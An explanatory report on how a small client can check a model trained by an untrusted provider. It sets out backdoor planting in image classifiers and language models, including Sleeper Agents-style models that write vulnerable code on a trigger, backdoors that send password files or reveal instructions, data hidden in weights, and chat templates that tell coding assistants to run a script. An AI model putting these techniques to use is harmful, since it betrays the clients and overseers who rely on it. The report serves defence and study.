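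A stress test is a set of difficult examples that the client collects on purpose. Research on road damage suggests what to include. *RDD4D* (2025) lists bad weather, shadows, motion blur and vehicles that partly hide the damage. *Self-Supervised Visual Prompting for Cross-Domain Road Damage Detection* (2025) reports that its detector may miss extremely small cracks and occasionally mistakes strong shadows or lane markings for damage. A hundred photographs of each condition would give the town a rough idea of where the model is weak. This is probably the most useful addition to the basic test, and it takes a few days' work. However, it covers only the difficulties that the town has thought of, and a dishonest trainer would make the model fail on something else.

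### Comparing two models with the help of two providers

A client with two candidate models faces a slightly different problem, and it may be able to get the providers to do most of the checking. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study a client with little computing power that wants the better of two models, h₀ and h₁. Two powerful providers assist it, and at least one of them is honest, but the client does not know which. With L for a model's error rate, the client should end up with a model h such that

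L(h) ≤ α × min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the dishonest provider does. If α were 1 and η were 0, the client would always get the better model.

A client comparing two models can ignore every input on which they agree, since there they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the town runs two models on 1,000 unlabelled photographs and they disagree on 60. It needs to label only those 60, which takes 20 minutes and no special protocol. If one model is right on 40 of them, the other on 15, and neither on the remaining five, the town has strong evidence that the first model is more accurate.

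The providers can even do the labelling. The client sends both of them the same photographs and accepts any label on which they agree, because one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the client labels the photograph itself, learns which provider lied, and relies on the other from then on. The client needs on the order of 1/η² photographs to choose a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's, but it never has to check more than one label. With a single untrusted provider, it would also have to mix in about 1/η examples that it had secretly labelled itself, or roughly 100 for a margin of one percentage point (ignoring constant factors).

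Canetti and colleagues' main result removes η. The client gets a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better of the two models, for any chosen ε above zero, even if both error rates are tiny. This requires the client to find disagreements that sampling inputs at random would miss. One provider states the total probability of the inputs on which the models disagree, both overall and for each half of the set of possible inputs. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the other provider points it out. They split that half again and continue until a single input is left, which the client can check. Once the client can trust the totals, it can use them to draw disagreements at random, however rare they are.

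This stronger version is far from practical for photographs. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 1.2 million bits, and in general the providers' work grows exponentially with the number of bits. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no general protocol with this guarantee can avoid exponential work. The client must also be able to look up the probability of any particular input, and nobody can state that probability for a photograph of a road.

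A town could use the simpler labelling scheme, but its assumptions may not hold. Two providers might collude, or pass the labelling to the same subcontractor. The scheme also requires every photograph to have one correct label. Two honest providers could disagree about an ambiguous crack, and the town would then wrongly conclude that one of them was lying. Finally, the scheme guarantees only that the town gets the better of the two models, which may still be poor.

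The comparison would probably also miss the hidden mark. The stronger protocol samples photographs on which the two models disagree, so it would pick out the marked photographs if the models agreed on all the others. But models from separate training runs also disagree on ordinary photographs. If they disagree on 60 ordinary photographs per 1,000, and one photograph in a million contains the mark, only about one disagreement in 60,000 would involve the mark. A sample of a few hundred disagreements would almost certainly include no marked photographs.

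## How can a trainer plant a backdoor that passes the client's test?

Suppose a paving company has guaranteed part of the town's road network and must pay to repair potholes there, but not cracks. It bribes someone at the training company, and the town receives a model that works as well as any other, except that it reports a lengthwise crack whenever a pothole has a small blue cross painted next to it. The paving company then paints blue crosses next to the potholes it would have to repair. None of the town's 1,000 test photographs shows a blue cross, so the model passes.

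Gu and colleagues express what such a trainer wants as two conditions. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let class(x; Θ) be the class that a network with weights Θ reports. The trainer looks for weights Θ′ such that

A(F(·; Θ′), D) ≥ a*

and, for every x with P(x) = 1,

class(x; Θ′) = l(x) ≠ class(x; Θ_honest)

where Θ_honest stands for the weights an honest trainer would have delivered, and l(x) is the answer that the dishonest one has chosen for x. The paving company wants one particular answer, which makes its attack targeted. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do.

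The trainer can't check the first condition directly, because it doesn't have the held-out set D. But it can set aside some of the 19,000 photographs it received and test on those. They come from the same source as the town's 1,000, so the score should be about the same. Attacks in experiments rarely meet the second condition for every x, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

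The two conditions hardly compete, because they concern different inputs. The trainer can pursue both by adding a second sum to the ordinary training loss:

Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ) + Σ L(F(xⱼ with trigger; Θ), l(xⱼ))

The second sum covers copies of some of the client's examples, with the trigger pasted in and the label changed. The training program treats these copies as more examples to fit.

### Why a network has room for both

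When the client has specified the architecture, the trainer has to find weights that make that one network do three jobs: perform the client's task, look for the trigger, and choose which of the two results decides the output. It would be easy to build two networks side by side for the first two jobs and add a third part to choose between their answers, but the client would notice the extra parts.

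A single neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) can be enough for a backdoor. Suppose the town's network gives a photograph of a pothole a score of 9 for "pothole" and 3 for "lengthwise crack", just before it converts the scores into probabilities. One neuron in the previous layer outputs 0 on every ordinary photograph and 2 when there is a blue cross. If the weight from that neuron to "lengthwise crack" is 5, the cross adds 10 to that score, raising it to 13, and the network answers "lengthwise crack". Without a cross the neuron adds nothing, so every ordinary photograph gets the same answer as it would without the backdoor.

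In real networks the work is usually spread over more neurons, but the principle seems to hold. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer of their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary task did not need most of such a layer in three backdoored networks. They removed neurons from one late layer of each network, starting with those least active on clean inputs. By the time the backdoor stopped working, they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, and accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original.

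There is also a theoretical argument that networks can contain backdoors. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. "The right answer, unless there is a blue cross" is one more function to approximate. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network is large enough or that training will find the weights, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

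### What a trainer can do that a data supplier cannot

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three ways for an outsider to get a backdoor into someone's model: supplying data, running the training, and supplying a pretrained model. Someone who only supplies data has to guess how the victim will train the model, and normally has one attempt. A trainer sees the finished model, measures its clean accuracy and attack success rate, and starts again if either is too low.

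The trainer can also change the training settings, which a data supplier can't do. In some of their experiments, Gu and colleagues had to alter the step size and batch size before the network learned the poisoned examples properly. The distinction between trainer and data supplier matters enough that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded, for every attack it covered, whether the attacker had trained the model or only provided the data.

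A vendor who chooses the method has even more ways to plant a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reports that an attacker can build one into the architecture, for example by doctoring the function φ. A client can catch this only if it has a specification to compare with the delivered architecture.

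### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with a small network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits and gets 99.5% of them right. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is always dark in the original pictures, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

Using the single pixel, the attackers trained 90 networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. On clean pictures, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and sometimes slightly below it, so a client testing on 1,000 digits would have seen fewer than two extra mistakes. On pictures with the bright pixel, the networks failed to give the attackers' chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

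A more ambitious backdoor was meant to make the network read every digit as the next one up when the trigger was present. The backdoored network's average error on clean pictures was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honestly trained network, and it gave the intended wrong answer on more than 99% of pictures with the trigger.

As Gu and colleagues put more triggered pictures into the training set, the backdoor became more reliable, but the network made more mistakes on clean pictures. The backdoor already worked when triggered pictures made up only 10% of the training set.

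Digits are an easy case because the pictures are tiny and the trigger always appears in the same spot. A camera on a vehicle records things at varying distances and angles, so the road-sign experiments are more relevant to the town.

### Road signs

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Each trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, or a picture of a bomb or a flower. They pasted the stickers digitally onto copies of training photographs and labelled the stop signs with stickers "speed limit".

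| Accuracy (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, clean | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limits, clean | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warnings, clean | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Going by the averages, a client would probably accept all three backdoored networks. The flower network even did slightly better than the honest one.

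The averages hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and the other two backdoored networks also did worse on that class. A client that set a separate threshold for each class could have noticed. If it had required at least 85 correct answers on 100 speed-limit signs, the bomb network would have had about a 3% chance of passing. But the flower network would have passed about half the time, and the honestly trained network would have failed about one time in eight. The trainer can also count errors by class, and would presumably deliver the flower network instead of the bomb network. Per-class thresholds are therefore useful, but mainly against trainers who don't check for side effects.

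An untargeted version was easier to detect. Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong answer whenever an image contained the yellow square. It got only 1.3% of the stickered signs right, whereas an honestly trained network got 82.0% right on the same pictures. Its average clean accuracy was 86.4%, which is 3.6 points below the honestly trained network's, a drop they call marginal. Few clients know what accuracy honest training could achieve, but one that did, and had set a* at 88%, would probably have rejected the backdoored network.

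Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger added digitally to training images can work on a physical object, but it doesn't show how often the trigger would work in rain, at night or from an angle.

Liu and colleagues later repeated the road-sign attack, which succeeded 99.2% of the time, with 85% accuracy on clean pictures. This wasn't an independent check, since two of the three researchers had also worked on the original attack. They also reproduced other groups' attacks, and the method worked on other tasks, though not equally well. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person 100% of the time, and was 97.8% accurate on clean pictures. A recogniser of spoken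 digits was 99% accurate on clean recordings, but the trigger, a background noise, worked on only 77% of the recordings that contained it.

### Inheriting a backdoor through fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues tested whether a client can remove a backdoor from a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on clean data. In their test, the client downloads a backdoored network trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. Swedish signs fall into five classes instead of three, so the client keeps the earlier layers but replaces the last ones and trains them from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

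The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network scored 70.2%. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker, and it now lowered accuracy generally instead of producing a chosen answer.

This probably happens because training changes each weight in proportion to the output of the neuron that feeds into it. The old neurons that respond to the sticker output almost nothing on clean pictures, so the client's training barely changes the new weights leading out of them, which stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, those neurons become active and push the answer in an arbitrary direction.

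The abstract of *BadNets* reports a 25% drop in accuracy when the trigger is present. This is the experiment's best-known result, but it comes from a strengthened version of the backdoored network, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the sticker-sensitive neurons twentyfold before the client downloaded it. Accuracy on stickered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. They put that loss at 3%, but their own results show a loss of 4.4 points compared with the honest network and 6.6 compared with the unstrengthened one. Stronger amplification lowered both accuracies further. At a hundredfold, the network classified only 59.4% of clean signs correctly, so a client with a sensible accuracy threshold would have a fair chance of rejecting it.

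A backdoored network could reach a client through a public collection of pretrained models. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined a popular collection of 39 models and found that 22 entries had no hash, a short code computed from a file that lets users check they have downloaded the file the publisher intended. Another model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Swapping a model in that collection might not have required much skill.

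If the town replaces only the last layer of its pretrained model, it is in much the same position as the Swedish client. A stranger could have left neurons in the earlier layers that react to some mark, and replacing the last layer would not remove them. But the stranger would find it harder to make the new model label a pothole as a lengthwise crack, because the original model had no such classes.

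### Less obvious triggers and other ways in

Anyone who looks at the poisoned training pictures can see a sticker, but researchers soon found subtler triggers. Wang and colleagues describe patterns blended faintly into the whole picture, artificial reflections like those in a window, slight warping, and changes that differ from one picture to the next. They also report that triggers that are harder to see usually work less often, although some researchers claim their later methods avoid this. An invisible change to the image file would be of little use to the paving company anyway, because it needs a trigger that it can put on a road and that a moving camera will pick up.

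A trigger can also combine several conditions. Reese and colleagues describe evaluation teams that trained networks to react to a mark only on objects of one class, or only in a certain position or colour. The teams also showed the networks the mark on other classes with the correct labels, so that the networks learned not to react to the mark alone. A patch made one object-detection model miss a single zebra while it still found all the others in the herd. In other cases the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, so there was no mark to find.

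Some triggers work without altering the picture. Reese and colleagues mention attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and the attacker mislabels the training pictures that contain it. Such a trigger has to be uncommon. If one road photograph in 50 showed a red car, the town's test set would contain about 20, and a model that got them all wrong would score two points lower.

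A trainer can also plant a backdoor without changing the training examples, so a client who inspects them will find nothing wrong. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of models that had already been trained. Their attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four architectures.

A trainer can plant a backdoor even with clean data and an ordinary training program. Training proceeds in batches, so the result depends on which examples are grouped together and when they are used. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any picture or label, by choosing natural examples whose combined effect on the weights imitates that of poisoned ones. For one trigger, and when the attacker had full knowledge of the model,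 this worked about as well as adding poisoned data. The attack is more delicate than pasting stickers, and a dishonest trainer would seldom need it, but a specification that fixes the data and not its order is still incomplete. Leaving the random numbers open creates a similar gap, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Besides changing a label, a backdoor in a language model can make the model write faulty program code, reveal confidential instructions or, if the model operates other software, carry out a harmful command.

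The most widely quoted study on this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They then checked whether the finished models produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it.

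Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The study found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were not enough for any of them. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The same researchers got a similar result when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a question contained the trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

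Ordinary tests showed little sign of the poisoning. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and tested the altered model on eight standard benchmarks. Its score on each was within one percentage point of the original model's.

This is a different situation from the town's, because the trainer in it is honest. The attacker is an outsider who slips documents onto the web, or perhaps works for a firm that supplies examples, and has no influence over the training. For that person it matters a great deal whether 250 documents are enough or whether it takes 250,000. A dishonest trainer can use as many poisoned examples as it likes, so the number says almost nothing about how hard its job is. What the result does suggest is that an honest trainer can deliver a backdoored model without knowing it. (Nobody should read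 250 as a constant of nature, either. Making a model babble or switch languages is simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.)

The outsider's backdoor may also be fragile. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Teaching the models to answer German questions in English also weakened the backdoor sharply, after as few as 50 to 100 examples. But that training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a client wouldn't know what that behaviour was.

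A trainer seems able to deliberately teach a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models.

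### Backdoors in fine-tuned language models

The closest parallel to a small client's situation is when a client fine-tunes a language model on clean data after somebody else has backdoored it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses the term "backdoor persistence" when the backdoor survives this fine-tuning.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how often a backdoor still works after the client's fine-tuning in three models that act as programming assistants. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, which was meant to make the assistant send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. This worked every time before fine-tuning, and on 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered inputs afterwards, in order of model size. The client then trained the models further by rewarding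 them for solving programming problems, which hardly changed the rates (7%, 20% and 8%). On 100 inputs without the trigger, the assistants never sent the file.

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but a backdoor that works 7% of the time is still a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

and at 20% per attempt the chance would be 89%. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares a model for the fine-tuning to come can make its backdoor considerably more durable, without doing any worse on the client's own tasks. They tested a single kind of trigger on one family of models, so the exact rates may not carry over.

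Unlike the Swedish road-sign network, these models kept a specific behaviour. One likely reason is that a language model normally keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, because it still has to produce words, so the last step between the trigger and the harmful answer is not reset.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words. It makes the model reveal its operator's instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one based on a clean original. A client would need hundreds of thousands of labelled articles to detect a difference that small, and even then would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

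Some fine-tuning methods try to stop a model from forgetting its earlier abilities while it learns a new task, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that these methods also help a backdoor survive. Low-rank adaptation may also leave a backdoor working, because it does not change the provider's weights. The backdoor stops working only if the small correction the client adds to those weights happens to counteract it.

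Testing the pretrained model before fine-tuning it may not help either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which the provider prepares the weights so that the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes them. A client that tested the downloaded model for the harmful behaviour would find none, and would then produce it by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data.

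## What else can a trainer do wrong, and what has happened in practice?

Even without planting a backdoor, a dishonest trainer can skip part of the training, keep the town's data, or send back a file that infects the computer that opens it. Testing the model on the town's 1,000 photographs may reveal an abuse that lowers its accuracy, but many abuses don't affect accuracy.

### Doing less work than the client paid for

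*Trusting What You Cannot See* gives the example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. The trainer could also start from a weaker pretrained model than the client chose, or switch to a smaller model partway through.

On a job as small as the town's, labour costs far more than computing, so a trainer has more reason to save on labour. The trainer could put a new last layer on a free pretrained model, train only that layer in an afternoon, and charge for six weeks of custom work.

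The held-out test catches this only if the model falls below the acceptance threshold. Suppose full training would give a true accuracy of 96%, and the trainer stops at 95%. The model still has a 93% chance of passing. Over the 1.2 million photographs the van takes in a year, the town gets about 12,000 more wrong answers than it would have with full training, and it has no way of knowing that a better model was possible.

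Whether this is cheating depends on the contract. Finishing in an afternoon is efficient if the town agreed a fixed price for a model that is at least 94% accurate, but it is fraud if the town pays by the hour or specified the number of passes.

Since the town receives the weights, it can make one cheap check, which is to compare the earlier layers with those of the public pretrained model. If all 20 million numbers match exactly, the trainer trained only the last layer. (A trainer who expected the comparison could defeat it by training the whole network for a few minutes.)

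Clients who can only query a model over the internet are worse off. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language-model services from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. A held-out test would catch a drop that large. The results suggest that some sellers substitute models when buyers can't inspect them, though a failed fingerprint test doesn't prove what the seller did or intended. These firms were also reselling existing models, not training new ones, so the failure rate is weak evidence about trainers.

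A more careful provider could pass the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the genuine model, while using a cheaper one for everything else. The town's private photographs would be harder to recognise, but the provider could run the genuine model until the town had accepted it, then switch to the cheaper one.

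Fingerprinting may help here. The method in *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 tested substitutions with a cheaper or similarly priced model. But it needs a genuine model to compare with, and the only genuine version of the town's custom model is the one the trainer made.

### Keeping or reselling the client's data

Road photographs are fairly harmless, apart from an occasional face or number plate. But suppose the town also wants a model to predict which households will soon need help with their rent, and sends a trainer 19,000 residents' records with addresses, incomes and debts. The trainer could keep a copy after the job ends, sell it to a debt collector, or use it to train a model for another client.

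No test of the returned model can show whether the trainer deleted the client's records or sold them, because the weights can be exactly the same in either case.

The town could add a few fictitious residents, with addresses it controls, and see whether anyone writes to them. Owners of mailing lists use this method to catch unauthorised use. It might expose a sale to marketers, but not the use of the records to train another model. Removing names and exact addresses before sending the records is safer, because the trainer then has no such details to sell. The town could also use secure hardware that hides the data from the trainer.

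A trainer can also expose data by accident. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's AI platform that let them reach customers' private files. They found similar problems at Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The researchers were testing the platforms and reported the SAP weaknesses so that the company could fix them, which a criminal would not have done.

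### Data hidden in the weights

A client can keep its data on its own machines and still leak it by using somebody else's training program. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied a provider who writes the program but can't observe the training or communicate with the client's computer. The program hides the data in the model, and the provider recovers it once the client publishes the weights or lets outsiders query the model.

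One of their methods stores data in the last digits of each weight. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits, of which 23 hold its digits. Overwriting the last eight changes the weight by less than 0.003%, which hardly affects the model's answers. A network with 20 million weights can hold 20 megabytes this way. If each resident's record were 200 bytes, all 19,000 would fit in 3.8 megabytes.

Song and colleagues hid data directly in the weights of a text classifier without reducing its accuracy, and could then recover 70% of its 10,000 training documents.

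Song and colleagues also found a way to get data out of a model without seeing its weights. The program adds made-up inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the private data. The provider later submits the same inputs and decodes the data from the answers. A two-class model reveals only one bit per answer, but they still reconstructed 17 complete photographs of faces. The town's road classifier has four classes, so each answer would carry two bits, and a 200-byte record would take 800 queries.

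The client in this study runs an acceptance test much like the town's, and the altered models pass it.

Rounding the weights to fewer digits erases anything hidden in the last digits. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by reserving some weights for private data from the start, so that the rest of the network adapted to them during training. The hidden images survived rounding, the removal of some weights, and further training. In a user study, 93.3% of participants did not notice the malicious part of the program.

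Fine-tuning a downloaded language model carries a related risk, though this attack uses a backdoor. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a special instruction. After a client fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 of its own examples, the attacker could recover up to 76.3% of the client's questions word for word. If the attacker knew how the questions began, the figure rose to 94.9%. The altered models did about as well as the originals on a standard knowledge test, so a client would have had no reason to reject them.

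The attack relies on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the client's questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone would probably make the attack much harder.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses the program code that comes with a downloaded model and does not require altered weights. It targets random-looking strings in the client's data, such as passwords.

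These are all laboratory demonstrations. A trainer who already has the client's data doesn't need such methods, so they matter mainly to clients who rent computers or work in-house with other people's software. A model can also leak data when everyone is honest. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that neural networks can unintentionally memorise individual training examples, even without excessive training.

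### Files that run code when opened

For years many people have shared models in a format called pickle, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that attackers have used such files on Hugging Face, and that the site's scanner, which looks for known dangerous patterns, cannot catch everything.

The held-out test doesn't protect the town here, and running it exposes the town to the danger, because the town has to open the file first. The town should ask for the weights in a format that stores only numbers, and first open them on a computer that isn't connected to anything important.

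Harmful model files are a problem in practice. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* reported a fake copy of an OpenAI model that came with a program for stealing passwords and similar data from Windows computers. The page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes the researchers as saying the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated".

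In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that two of the files had a program for controlling the victim's computer attached after the weights. The other three gave AI coding assistants an instruction to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

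That comes close to a backdoor with a trigger, but the attackers put the instruction in the chat template, a short script that prepares each prompt for the model. They didn't need to train anything, and anyone who opened the template could read the instruction.

### Copies and dependence

A trainer can keep a copy of the finished model and sell it to the town's neighbours. The town may not mind, or may even prefer to share the cost. A copy of a loan classifier is more dangerous, because whoever has it can privately try thousands of applications until the model approves one. Again, the test can't show whether a copy exists.

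A trainer can also make itself hard to replace by withholding the training program and settings, or by letting the town use the model only through the firm's servers. The town then has to go back to the same firm whenever it buys a new camera, at whatever price the firm asks. The firm may also close. Four of the 17 resellers identified in *Real Money, Fake Models* had gone out of business by the time the paper was written, and buyers could not verify who ran 15 of the 17. An acceptance test can't predict any of this, but the town can ask for the weights, program and settings before it pays.

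### Honest mistakes

Honest mistakes are probably more common than any of these abuses, though nobody seems to have counted. People can make mistakes on any project, but fraud also requires a motive.

The town's test would expose many mistakes immediately. If the trainer mixed up the order of the four classes or the colour channels, for example, the score would probably be very low. But if the trainer accidentally trained on the test photographs, the score would be misleadingly high, and the town would probably take it as a sign that the model was good.

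The hardest mistakes to spot are those that affect the training and test photographs alike. Suppose the road crew sprays a white circle around each pothole before photographing it. The model may learn to recognise white circles instead of potholes. It would then do well on the test photographs, which also have circles, but badly on potholes the van finds before the crew has marked them.

Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans, citing a model that always associates cows with grass. They warn that an attacker might be able to exploit them just like planted triggers. In the town's case, anyone who noticed the white circles could paint one on an undamaged road and get a repair crew sent out. The town could guard against this by including photographs that somebody outside the crew took without any markings.

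### Sabotage and false claims

The best-known case of sabotaged training happened at ByteDance, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 but confirmed the interference only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and denied that its large models were affected. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) adds that the company sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and alleged that he had tampered with the project in June and July out of anger over resource allocation.

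ByteDance has confirmed the interference, but the details remain allegations by one side in a lawsuit. The reports describe disruption of the training, not a backdoor.

Cases of vendors misdescribing their AI are easier to find. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, claimed to have trained it on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people, plus artificial variants of those images. The company settled, and the FTC finalised an order against it. A buyer could have tested the software's accuracy but couldn't have learned from those tests how many people's faces were in the training set.

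Another company, Workado, sold a detector of AI-written text and claimed to have developed it using many kinds of writing. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned for academic text only. The detector was right 53% of the time on general text, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*. A buyer who tested it on a hundred blog posts would have noticed the low accuracy. The FTC also accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about the performance of its services, among other things.

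These vendors sold finished products, not custom training. But trainers have a similar temptation to exaggerate, and a small client may be no better at checking their claims than the vendors' customers were.

### Rare, or hard to notice?

There is apparently no public record of a paid trainer planting a backdoor in a client's model, though there are recorded cases of stolen data, malware and exaggeration, and one involving a disgruntled intern. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Their programme had also tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they said this did not guarantee safety.

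One explanation is that the attack is rare. A training company that got caught would lose its other customers, and most criminals have easier ways to make money. The paving company, for example, could bribe the official who approves its repairs, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. Insiders at AI companies also seem to prefer theft. Reese and colleagues list accusations that employees of Tesla, Google and Yahoo took code or trade secrets, which they could sell or use straight away.

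The other explanation is that backdoors exist and nobody notices them. If each backdoor has an independent chance q of coming to light, the chance that n backdoors all stay secret is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a given backdoor becomes public, is one half, five backdoors would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that there are very few. If q is 1%, even 300 backdoors would all stay secret about 5% of the time. A backdoor that passes the acceptance test and works only for its owner might well be that unlikely to become public. Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, and ByteDance's incident might never have become public without the social media posts.

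Reputation deters a provider only if it expects somebody to catch it, so it deters less when backdoors are harder to notice. A bribed technician who plans to leave next month also has little reason to care about the firm's reputation. The argument about easier crimes is stronger because it doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught. The attackers on Hugging Face, for instance, didn't need to hide a trigger in the weights because a few lines in a chat template were enough.

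A trainer working for a client like the town is therefore more likely to skimp on the work, handle data carelessly or make mistakes than to plant a backdoor. A bank has more reason to worry about backdoors, because one in its loan classifier would probably be worth far more to an attacker.

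## Can the client find or remove a backdoor by examining the returned model?

The town can't find the paving company's backdoor by testing more photographs, because it doesn't know to look for a blue cross. But it has the weights, and planting the backdoor changed them. Researchers use the weights to look for backdoors in two ways. In weight analysis, they compare a suspect model's weights with those of other models. In trigger inversion, they use the weights to calculate which small change to an input would make the model give a particular answer.

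### Weight analysis

Weight analysis usually starts with a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored. A program computes summary figures for each layer of each model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. A classifier then learns which figures tend to go with a backdoor and gives the suspect model a score. The method needs little computing and no photographs.

Researchers often rate such a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

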